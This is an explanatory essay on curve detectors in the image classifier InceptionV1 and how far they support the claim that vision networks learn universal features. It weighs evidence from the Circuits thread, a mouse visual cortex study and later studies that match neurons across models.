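# Curve detectors across vision networks as evidence that features are universal

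## What are curve detectors, and what was claimed about them?

Curve detectors are units in image-recognition networks that respond to curved lines and boundaries, each most strongly at a particular orientation. They form during training, without anyone designing them, in networks whose only task is to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. In 2020 a team at OpenAI described one such network's curve detectors in detail in the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, and reported that several other networks contain them too. The team offered this as evidence for the broader universality hypothesis, the idea that different neural networks learn analogous features and assemble them in analogous ways.

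### The network and its parts

The network was InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which processes an image in a sequence of layers made up of neurons, also known as channels. A neuron takes the previous layer's outputs within a small window of the image, multiplies them by learned numbers called weights, and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it and is said to fire. Otherwise it outputs zero. The neuron repeats this calculation at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers called activations, one per position.

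Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay of the thread, identified features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer. A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction, and the essay treated each curve detector as a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features in successive layers together with the weights that connect them.

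Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called superposition. One likely result is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, as one in InceptionV1 does to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

### The curve detectors of layer mixed3b

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in several layers, but most of the research concerns ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer from the input. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the curve detectors likely the best characterised neurons in the network. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, with a wide tolerance on either side. They fire a little more strongly when the colours on the two sides of the curve differ or when short lines run perpendicular to it.

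The ten neurons form a family. Each responds to the same arc at a different rotation, and together they span the full 360 degrees, apart from some gaps. (A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees. An arc that opens upwards becomes one that opens downwards.) Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, put the relation into an equation. Let f(x) be the list of ten activations at some point in an image x, and let g be a rotation by a tenth of a turn. Then

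f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Rotating the image about that point gives the same ten numbers, shifted one place along the list. For the real neurons, this is only approximately true.

Many other neurons respond to curved shapes but are not considered curve detectors. Detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes use curves as components of a larger shape. Line and corner detectors respond to shapes that resemble curves, and a curve detector may fire weakly for those shapes as well. The boundary is partly a matter of judgement. The team concluded that neuron 406 of the next layer, mixed4a, is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions than as a detector of upward-facing curves with some odd secondary responses, which it at first resembles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle.

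### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether individual neurons detect anything a person could name. A neuron that seems to detect dog heads might instead respond to a fur texture found mostly on heads, and several papers argued that networks rely largely on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice. Olah and colleagues therefore gave seven arguments that the curve detectors do detect curves, four about the neurons' behaviour and three about the weights.

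Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen neuron. For the mixed3b neurons, this reliably produces curves, even when the researchers add a term that rewards variety among the resulting images. Because the procedure adds only what makes the neuron fire more, it is evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire, not just that they correlate with its firing. It reveals little about the weaker responses that make up most of a neuron's activity. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared such images to well-chosen variable names in a computer program, in that they give some evidence of what a neuron does but do not settle the question.

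Dataset photographs that activate a curve detector strongly show curves in the expected orientation, while those that activate it moderately show curves that are too flat, interrupted or somewhat tilted. The team studied one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b), most closely. One team member sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and "opposing" curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight linking it to 3b:379, which gives the amount that activation contributed to the neuron's total input. The contributions came from the curves in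 the images.

Neuron 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones. A count of the times it fires therefore consists almost entirely of weak responses, and clear curves make up very little of it. The researchers argued for multiplying each activation by its probability instead, which approximates how much that level of activity contributes to the neuron's output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation.

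The reason for the remaining 45% is unclear. The team attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. There is some evidence of labelling errors, since the attribution images revealed subtle curves in many photographs that the labeller had marked as having none, and the labeller had begun to see after-images after looking at hundreds of curves. But we can't tell from the 55% figure alone whether the neuron was responding to missed curves or responding weakly to something else, which later layers would receive mixed in with the curve signal. The figure is also based on one person's labels for only one of the ten neurons.

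Clean curves are rare in photographs, so the researchers also drew their own, varying the orientation, curvature, colour and fill. These drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Straight lines and sharp corners produced much weaker responses, and the peak activation rose as the researchers gradually rounded an angle into an arc. This is probably the best evidence that the neurons respond to curvature and not to any shape with the right orientation. The drawings also showed that the detectors can be fragile, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

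The fourth argument, joint tuning, is about the whole family of detectors. Rotating a photograph that makes one detector fire lowers that detector's activation and raises the next one's. Each neuron's response peaks around its preferred orientation and falls off on either side. There is no obvious reason why neurons that merely happened to correlate with curves would divide up the orientations this way.

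The other three arguments come from the weights. A curve detector in mixed3b gets its input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights from one earlier detector to one later detector form a five-by-five grid of positions. When the two share an orientation, the positive weights trace the larger curve, so the later neuron fires when small curve segments lie along it. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path and suppress the response. This pattern rotates from one curve detector in the family to the next. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights that anything other than curves makes these neurons fire, but they also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

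Later layers use these neurons as we would expect if they detect curves. Curve detectors feed into detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature in mixed4a. A circle detector combines curve detectors of all orientations, each positioned where its arc would lie on the circle. Olah and colleagues also describe neurons with the reverse arrangement, in which the arcs face away from the centre, and call them evolute detectors.

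The last and most demanding argument is that if the researchers understand the algorithm, they should be able to write it themselves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did so in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Olah describes the work as a "clean room" exercise, in which a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors, without copying the trained weights. The artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they do not cope with varied colours and textures as the originals do. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, the team also inserted hand-coded neurons into the network and mostly recovered its original performance.

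The circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah described it as the largest circuit reverse-engineered to date. Symmetry made the work manageable because the early layers repeat the same patterns at different rotations, so a researcher who understands one copy largely understands the others. Olah estimated that this reduced the work by up to a factor of 50.

A working reimplementation shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves. It does not show that the trained neurons do nothing else, and Olah and colleagues did not claim that it does. They concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to its own orientation, and that any other stimulus that triggers them must be rare or trigger them weakly. Because the seven kinds of evidence are so different, that conclusion looks sound for InceptionV1, although the unexplained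 45% is the main gap.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Curve detectors were the first worked example in an essay with much wider ambitions. Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
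3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

The essay called all three claims speculative. It took its format from three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and noted that Schwann's third claim was badly wrong.

The seven arguments support the claims about features and circuits, at least for one family of neurons in one network. They don't address universality, because a detector can be real in InceptionV1 and absent from every other network. The essay based its claim of universality on sightings of similar neurons in networks such as AlexNet and VGG19, and it described this evidence as anecdotal.

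Universality matters because this kind of research is slow. The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, and it contains only ten neurons out of about 10,000. If the findings carry over to other networks, the effort is justified. Olah and colleagues imagined something like a periodic table of visual features that researchers could compile once and consult for each new model. If the findings do not carry over, researchers would have to pick a few models that are particularly important to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared this to anatomy in a world where every animal species had an unrelated body plan, so that people would study humans, a few domestic animals and little else. Circuits research could continue in such a world, but researchers would have to understand each new network from scratch. There could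 also be a middle case in which only some lessons transfer.

Olah wanted reverse engineering to let auditors catch safety problems that nobody had thought to test for. An auditor who can reuse earlier findings has far less work to do.

### Three strengths of the universality claim

The third claim can mean several things, and evidence for one version may be no evidence for another.

The most modest version of the universality claim is that some early-layer features recur across networks. This is uncontroversial for the first layer, since vision networks trained on natural images reliably learn Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes at particular orientations. Curve detectors are interesting partly because they lie a few layers deeper, between these accepted edge detectors and the detectors of ears or faces that many researchers doubted.

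The stronger claim that features recur at all depths does not follow from the modest one. Photographs of almost anything contain edges and curves, so detecting them is useful for most visual tasks. Features in later layers depend more on the task. For example, InceptionV1 has many neurons that detect dog heads and snouts, and it has to distinguish about a hundred dog breeds in ImageNet. A snout detector would be much less useful to a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

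The strongest version of the claim is that networks also share circuits, meaning that the same arrangement of weights builds the same features in each network. Finding the same features in two networks is not enough to show this, because the networks could compute them in different ways, much as two programmers can write different code for the same function.

Olah and colleagues described the evidence needed to establish the claim for features and for circuits. For features, researchers would have to characterise several carefully and then show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. For example, a fur texture detector in one network and a dog body detector in another would fire on many of the same photographs even though they are different features. For circuits, researchers would have to find analogous features over several layers in multiple models and show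 that the same weight structure connects them in each.

Later reviews divide universality differently, into weak and strong forms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define weak universality as networks converging on analogous solutions, though the specific features and circuits may vary. Strong universality means that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. They reported evidence for the weak form but not for the strong one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes the two forms by whether networks share algorithms or internal representations, and suggests that detailed findings would transfer more readily between models if the strong form held. Both definitions concern how closely networks must agree, not how much of each network must agree. Curve detectors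 could recur in nearly identical form in every vision network even if the later layers had little in common.

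## How strong was the original evidence from other networks?

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues presented their evidence from other networks as two rows of feature visualizations from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. One row showed curve detectors. The other showed high-low frequency detectors, which are neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and smooth texture on the other, as in a photograph of a sharply focused bird against a blurred background.

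All four networks classify images, but their designs differ. AlexNet, from 2012, has eight layers. VGG19 is a plain stack of 19, and ResNetV2-50 has 50, with shortcuts that let information skip some of them. Olah and colleagues also mentioned seeing these low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. They wrote that every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined contained curve detectors, but they didn't say how many models they had examined. They called the evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks.

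For curve detectors, the team completed only the first step of their own standard, a close study of the feature, and only in InceptionV1. They made seven arguments about the curve detectors there but published only one of them, feature visualization, for other networks. The thread contains no hand-sorted photographs for VGG19, no drawn curves for AlexNet, and no curve circuit from either. Feature visualizations alone could make a neuron look like a curve detector when it isn't one, as happened with InceptionV1's neuron 406 until the team checked which photographs activate it.

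The team had planned to fill this gap with a comparison of models, the last of three articles on the curve family. The first covered the neurons' behaviour. The second, *Curve Circuits*, appeared in January 2021 and covered their circuits in InceptionV1. Distill's contents page for the thread still describes the first article as the start of a three-part series, but the comparison is not among the nine articles listed there.

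Later work in the thread did not replace the original evidence. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose layers split into parallel branches, and found that similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch. They reported that branches specialising in curves seem to be quite common, but that they had carefully characterised only the one in InceptionV1. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) wrote that this kind of circuit research had still left other architectures largely unexplored.

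### High-low frequency detectors

The thread's evidence for high-low frequency detectors is better. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 of them in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors in mixed3b, and identifies individual examples in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. It reports that the neurons in each network form a family that covers the full 360 degrees, although the exact orientations vary slightly.

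The detectors also occur at similar depths. The layer number divided by the total number of layers is about 33% for InceptionV1 and InceptionV4 and about 29% for AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. The agreement is less precise than it sounds, because AlexNet has so few layers that a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

The team then compared the weights, which they had not done for curve detectors. A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in general, with one kind on each side, or it could start from smaller neurons that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction.

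To find out which, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. Here the table contains the weight w from each earlier neuron n to each detector d, at each position p in the detector's window. The method finds the closest approximation of the form

w(d, p, n) ≈ a(d, p) · F(n) + b(d, p) · G(n)

F and G are two groups of earlier neurons. F(n) and G(n) are neuron n's shares in the first and second groups, and neither can be negative. The maps a and b show where each group excites the detector (positive values) or inhibits it (negative values).

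In InceptionV1, feature visualization produced generic fine texture for one group and generic coarse texture for the other. The team tested both groups on synthetic patterns and found that they respond to the fineness of a pattern and mostly ignore its orientation. The two maps are nearly opposite, with the coarse-texture group inhibiting the detector wherever the fine-texture group excites it. AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 showed the same two groups with the same opposition. The result also held in networks without the narrow bottleneck that might have pushed InceptionV1's weights at this point into a few groups.

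This comes much closer to the evidence that Olah and colleagues wanted for circuits. But the team asked for the two strongest components, so the method was bound to return two, and they did not report how much of the weights these two explain. They had also picked the detectors for responding to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, so the neurons had to get that information from their inputs. The new finding is that, in several networks, the information seems to come from neurons with no preferred direction. Outside InceptionV1, the team again relied on feature visualizations to identify the two groups.

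### Other explanations for the sightings

Even if every neuron pictured is what it appears to be, the examples might tell us little about universality, partly because of how the team chose them. The team searched layers with hundreds of neurons for particular features and showed the ones they found. They did not report how many neurons they looked through, how many of these resembled curve detectors, or what result they would have counted as a failure. For high-low frequency detectors, they displayed each neuron beside its most similar counterpart in InceptionV1, which makes the match look as close as possible.

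Without such counts, we can't tell how often a search like this would succeed by chance. Voss and colleagues counted 30 of the 480 neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b as curve-related, including detectors of circles and spirals. Suppose, for illustration, that each neuron in a layer of that size had a 1% chance of producing a picture that looks like a curve detector's. A search would then find about five on average, and would find none less than 1% of the time. A family that covers all orientations would be much harder to get by chance, so the reported families of high-low frequency detectors are stronger evidence than single pictures.

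The sightings could also reflect ImageNet's photographs more than anything about neural networks, since most of these networks learned from ImageNet. The Places365 sightings are some evidence against this, but they are among the least documented. In an AlexNet trained on Places, the team found only "candidate" high-low frequency detectors, in three orientations. Places365 also consists of photographs, with the blurred backgrounds that cameras produce. The team acknowledged that high-low frequency detectors might not form on some artificial dataset, though they expected to find them on most practical ones. A dependence on photographs would matter little to a researcher carrying findings from one photo classifier to another, but it would matter more for networks trained on, say, medical scans.

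The networks also share much of their design, which can make a pattern look more universal than it is. In the same thread, *Weight Banding* describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. All three have a pooling step, which merges activations from different positions, before their final layers. AlexNet has neither the pooling step nor the stripes. A researcher who had examined only the first three networks might have concluded that all vision networks develop stripes, but the stripes seem to depend on the pooling step.

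Curve detectors appear in AlexNet, so they can't depend on that pooling step. But every network named in the 2020 reports is convolutional. These networks apply small filters across the whole image, which may favour small, local shapes such as curves. The reports included no vision transformers, which process images differently.

Curve detectors are also unsurprising. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes them as a natural feature for a vision system and notes that researchers had already discovered them in the animal visual cortex. It is easy to see how a network could build them from edge detectors and why later layers would use them. Since almost any account of vision predicts curve detectors, finding them does little to favour one account over another. High-low frequency detectors are more informative because the team that found them had not expected them.

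Curve detectors have a slight preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve, which would be hard to predict from their function. The team called this combing and reported that it seems to occur in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places365. A shared quirk like this is better evidence of a common feature than a shared function is. Different features could serve the same function, but they would be less likely to have the same quirk.

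The strength of combing as evidence depends on its cause, which the team did not know. Real curves often have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Combing might also help later layers detect fur, sharpen the contrast between a curve and its surroundings, or be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. If it comes from wheels and clocks, it is one more effect of similar photographs. If it comes from the wiring, its recurrence suggests that different networks build their curve detectors in the same way, which would support the claim about circuits. Combing also occurs in line detectors and in most shapes derived from lines, so it may be a general property of early layers rather than a separate match. I think combing is modest evidence for universality, and it would be stronger if the team had reported how often they looked for it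 and did not find it.

### What the sightings can tell apart

A small calculation shows how well finding curve detectors in other networks could distinguish between three hypotheses: networks share no features beyond the first layer, share only early features, or share features at all depths. Each hypothesis implies a probability that a search of another network will find convincing curve detectors. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the three networks are AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.

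| Hypothesis | Chance of a sighting in one network | Chance of sightings in all three | Probability after the sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared beyond the first layer | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| Only early features shared | 0.95 | 0.857 | 46.7% |
| Features shared at all depths | 0.99 | 0.970 | 52.9% |

The third column is the second cubed (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, for example). The last column is the third rescaled to add up to 100%, which assumes that the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand.

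On these numbers, the sightings are about 107 times as likely if networks share only early features as if they share nothing, so the hypothesis that they share nothing is left with almost no probability. But the sightings are only 1.13 times as likely if networks share everything as if they share only early features. Those two hypotheses started out equally probable and end up at 53% for sharing everything and 47% for sharing only early features.

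Even the factor of 107 is generous, because multiplying treats the three networks as independent tests. If their shared photographs and design make them tend to succeed or fail together, three sightings are little more evidence than one. In the extreme case, where they always succeed or fail together, the factor drops to less than five.

Finding curve detectors in a hundred more networks would do little to separate the last two hypotheses, that only early features are shared and that all features are. Researchers would do better to look for later features or measure the overlap between whole layers. Suppose a dog snout detector had a 30% chance of appearing in another network if only early features are shared, and a 95% chance if all are. Finding the detector in three other networks would then favour the broader hypothesis by about 32 to 1.

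Olah and colleagues recognised this limit. They suspected that the universality hypothesis was true, but left open whether the low-level features they had seen were the exception or the rule. Three years later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that many features in vision models appear to be universal, and that universality is likely to be true "to at least some extent".

### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse brain

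*Zoom In* also proposed a much harder test. If artificial networks predicted a feature that neuroscientists did not know about, and neuroscientists then found it in a brain, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors could not pass this test because they were already known in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

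A possible match has since appeared in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a study of neurons in the first cortical area that processes vision. The researchers showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict those responses. They used this model to generate the image that should excite each neuron most, plus 20 more images per neuron, as different from one another as possible, that should each produce at least 85% of the maximum response. When they showed the images to the same mice, the varied images produced on average about 75% of the response to the single best image, fairly close to the prediction.

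Many of the neurons had a field in two parts. One part responds to a particular texture, no matter which piece of the texture falls there. The other responds strongly only to a fixed pattern. The University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), a press release on the study, gives a bird's plumage as an example of a texture and the arrangement of mouth and nose on a face as an example of a fixed pattern. When the researchers built images from these two parts, the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the varied images. For images made of texture alone, the figure was only 31%.

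The neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors in the fineness of the patterns they favour. In 76.5% of them, the texture part favoured finer patterns than the fixed part did. The researchers also took photographs of birds, replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns, and ran the results through their model. Of the model neurons, 99.1% responded most to an image containing a boundary, and 39.2% responded most to a boundary where only the fineness of the stripes changed. The two parts of the field lined up with the fine and coarse regions rather than with the bird and background themselves. High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 similarly fire where texture changes without any object boundary, although they contribute mainly to boundary detectors in the next layer.

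The mouse neurons also differ clearly from the InceptionV1 detectors. Both sides of a high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 respond to generic texture, whereas one part of the mouse neuron's field requires a specific pattern. The InceptionV1 detectors make up only 15 of the 256 neurons in their layer, while the preference in mice is a tendency across most of the neurons studied. That tendency is weak on natural images, where the median correlation between a neuron's predicted response and the fineness of the pattern was 0.09 in the texture part and −0.14 in the part that requires a specific pattern.

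Ding and colleagues themselves write in their discussion that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that biological and artificial vision may share this way of finding boundaries. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) went further in the abstract of an earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, where they suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The abstract of the published article leaves this out.

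High-low frequency detectors were known in networks before anyone reported them in mice, which fits the test that Olah and colleagues described. But Ding and colleagues set out to map which changes to an image a neuron tolerates, not to test a prediction about these detectors. One advantage is that they were not searching the brain for similar features, but this also means that nobody had specified beforehand how close the match had to be. With many known features in networks and many findings about the visual cortex, some pair was likely to look alike.

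The study's model is a convolutional network fitted to responses to ImageNet photographs, so the model itself may have introduced the resemblance. The checks in live mice make this unlikely for the two-part structure, which also appeared with a different model architecture. When the same procedure was applied to simulations of the two classical types of visual neuron, they showed almost none of the preference for finer patterns in the texture part. The boundary results are less secure because they rely only on the model's predictions.

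The match therefore falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind, but it weakens the objections about shared photographs and shared design. A mouse's visual system did not learn from ImageNet and is not a copy of InceptionV1. If it responds to the same kind of contrast, high-low frequency detectors are probably more than a quirk of one generation of image classifiers. But they are an early feature, and finding them in mice does not make it much more likely that two networks share detectors for ears or dog snouts.

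## How many features do networks share when the overlap is measured?

The 2020 findings suggest that a search for curve detectors in another network will probably succeed, but they don't show how much the two networks have in common. To measure that, researchers have to compare whole layers, including neurons that a paper wouldn't pick as examples. Several teams have done this since 2015. None of them tested specifically for curve detectors, so their results are only indirect evidence about them. The teams also defined "the same" feature differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

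### Pairing neurons one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues published an early measurement of this overlap in *Convergent Learning* (2015), five years before *Zoom In*. They trained four networks with the same AlexNet-based architecture on the same ImageNet photographs and task, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

The researchers ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the networks and recorded every neuron's activation at every position. For a neuron X in one network and a neuron Y in the same layer of another, they calculated the correlation

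c(X, Y) = E[(X − μX)(Y − μY)] / (σX · σY)

Here E is the average over all photographs and positions, μ is a neuron's mean activation, and σ is its standard deviation. Two neurons that always rise and fall together score 1, and two unrelated neurons score about 0. Because the formula divides by the standard deviations, a neuron can fire twice as strongly as its counterpart and still score 1.

There is more than one way to turn these correlations into pairs. Suppose each network has only two neurons in a layer, A1 and A2 in the first network and B1 and B2 in the second, with these correlations:

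| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Greedy matching pairs each neuron in the first network with the neuron it correlates with most in the second, even if that neuron is already paired. A1 and A2 both match B1, and the average correlation is 0.875. One-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once and selects the pairing with the highest total correlation. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.20, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. One-to-one matching therefore selects the second pairing, even though A1 correlates more strongly with B1, and the average falls to 0.825.

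Greedy matching can overstate the similarity between two networks, because it can match one neuron in the second network to many in the first. One-to-one matching can understate it when the networks use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. Li and colleagues imagine one network with six neurons for faces and another with five. The sixth neuron is matched to an almost unrelated one, even though both networks represent faces. The same would happen if one network covered the full circle of orientations with ten curve detectors and another did so with eight.

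In the first layer, the best greedy matches had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3. For most neurons there, greedy and one-to-one matching gave the same partner. Agreement was much lower in the later convolutional layers:

| Layer | Neurons | Share with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

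We can estimate where curve detectors would fall in this table. AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are about 29% of the way through the network, and in InceptionV1 the curve detectors come one layer after the high-low frequency detectors. If AlexNet has the same order, its curve detectors are in the second or third layer, where between 37% and 63% of neurons had no close counterpart. The curve detectors may well have been among the neurons that matched, but many other neurons in those layers did not, even though the networks differed only in their starting weights.

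A feature with no matching neuron in another network could still be there, spread over several neurons. To check, the researchers tried to predict each neuron's activation in one network from a weighted sum of activations in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, where a prediction needed an average of only 4.7 and 2.5 neurons, respectively. In the later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers did not know whether these layers had learned different things or the fitting procedure had failed.

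High correlations can also mislead, since a fur detector and a dog body detector could match well. The researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. That makes the pairs more trustworthy, but some could still be different features that tend to occur together.

### Matching neurons across different kinds of network

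*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to eight models that differ widely in design and training. They were three ResNet50s trained in different ways, two vision transformers and three image generators. Some learned from labels, some from captions, and some from images alone.

The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images and fed these to the other models. They resized the grids of activations to a common size and correlated every unit in the generator with every unit in each other model, regardless of layer. They kept only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each unit was among the other's five closest matches. A unit in the generator counted as shared if it had such a partner in every other model in the comparison. They then grouped duplicate units into concepts.

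Each dataset typically yielded about 50 concepts, and a dataset could be as narrow as images of a single ImageNet class. For the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, the angler's head, hand and shirt, and less object-like properties such as contours and shading.

The paper does not give the number of units searched, so it is hard to tell whether 50 is a lot. The standard ResNet50 design has about 22,700 channels if we count the output of every activation step. Fifty would be about 0.2% of these, although one concept can cover several units. But the test was strict, since a single model without a match was enough to exclude a unit, and a unit that rarely fires on pictures of tench had little chance of matching. The 50 concepts are therefore better read as proof that some units recur across very different models than as an estimate of how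 many do.

Of the shared concepts, edges and contours are the most relevant to curve detectors. But a unit that responds to an object's outline in every direction is not a curve detector, and *Rosetta Neurons* did not measure orientation tuning. The paper also warns that correlation can mislead. In one example, matched "tongue" units in two models fire where a dog's tongue would normally be, even though the tongue is not visible.

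### Shared neurons in larger models

The 2023 method did not test how many matches would arise by chance. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), added such a test and examined how the number of shared neurons changes with model size in language and vision models. For vision, the researchers matched image generators with three families of image-recognition models, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio. The models had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters, and between 40,000 and 600,000 neurons. All were transformers, but their training data and objectives differed.

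This time the team used 50,000 generated images spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, and two neurons had to be each other's single closest match. The number of shared neurons, R, followed a power law in the total number of neurons, N:

R ≈ c · N^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, so larger models share more neurons with each other but a smaller fraction of their total. From the smallest to the largest vision models, the total number of neurons, N, grows 15-fold, while the number shared, R, grows about four- to sevenfold. The shared fraction therefore drops to between a quarter and a half of what it was. Researchers who hope to reuse findings will see more familiar neurons in a larger model, but the number of unfamiliar ones grows faster.

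Two controls suggest that these matches are not artifacts of the method. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow consistently. When the team shuffled one trained model's activations so that the two models' responses came from mismatched inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The power law is less certain than its close fit suggests, because each curve for the vision models has only three to five sizes. Dravid and colleagues also report that the newer DINOv3 models are a failure case.

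To explain the shrinking fraction, the team proposed that features compete for neurons of their own. Rank the features by usefulness, and suppose that the usefulness of feature r falls off as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s(r) be how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network then maximises

Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that a first improvement to a feature is worth more than further polishing. The best allocation is s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked before a cut-off r₀, and zero for all later ones. Putting this back into the limit on total capacity shows that r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Only features that a neuron isolates cleanly should match across models, so the number of shared neurons grows at the same rate.

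The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2, but they don't test the explanation because the team had no separate measurement of β. A better test is to check the explanation's prediction that shared neurons respond more cleanly to one feature as models grow, while the rest do not. For each of several hundred neurons in OpenCLIP models, the team showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated it most strongly and asked whether the images had one coherent visual feature in common. The proportion of neurons that passed rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others.

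If this account is right, curve detectors are good candidates for sharing, since almost any visual task can use them. But the team did not look for curve detectors, and the matched neurons occurred throughout the networks, not just in early layers, with no consistent pattern across model sizes.

### Comparing whole representations

Two networks can hold the same information without having any neurons in common, so other researchers have compared patterns of activity across whole layers. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) counted a direction in one network's activity as universal if they could predict it from the activity of other networks. They found a set of directions shared by networks with different architectures and tasks, and these directions also best matched scans of human brains. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing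 universal object representations across vision models* that this earlier work left open what the shared directions represent.

Mahner and colleagues compared 162 models, of which 99 were convolutional and 51 were transformers. The set included AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which is another name for InceptionV1. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, and recorded the activity of its penultimate layer. For each model they then made a table S of how similar every two photographs were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and approximated it as

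S ≈ W · Wᵀ

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension. It gives every photograph a weight, and the photographs with the highest weights usually share some property, such as showing animals or being red.

To compare two models, the researchers paired their 50 dimensions one to one and calculated how closely the weights in each pair agreed, as a squared cosine similarity s. Lists of positive numbers always agree to some extent, so they corrected for chance. They shuffled one model's photographs 1,000 times, repeated the matching each time, and took the value a that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

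(s − a) / (1 − a)

with negative values set to zero. If s were 0.40 and a were 0.10, for example, the corrected score would be 0.33. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score across the other 161 models.

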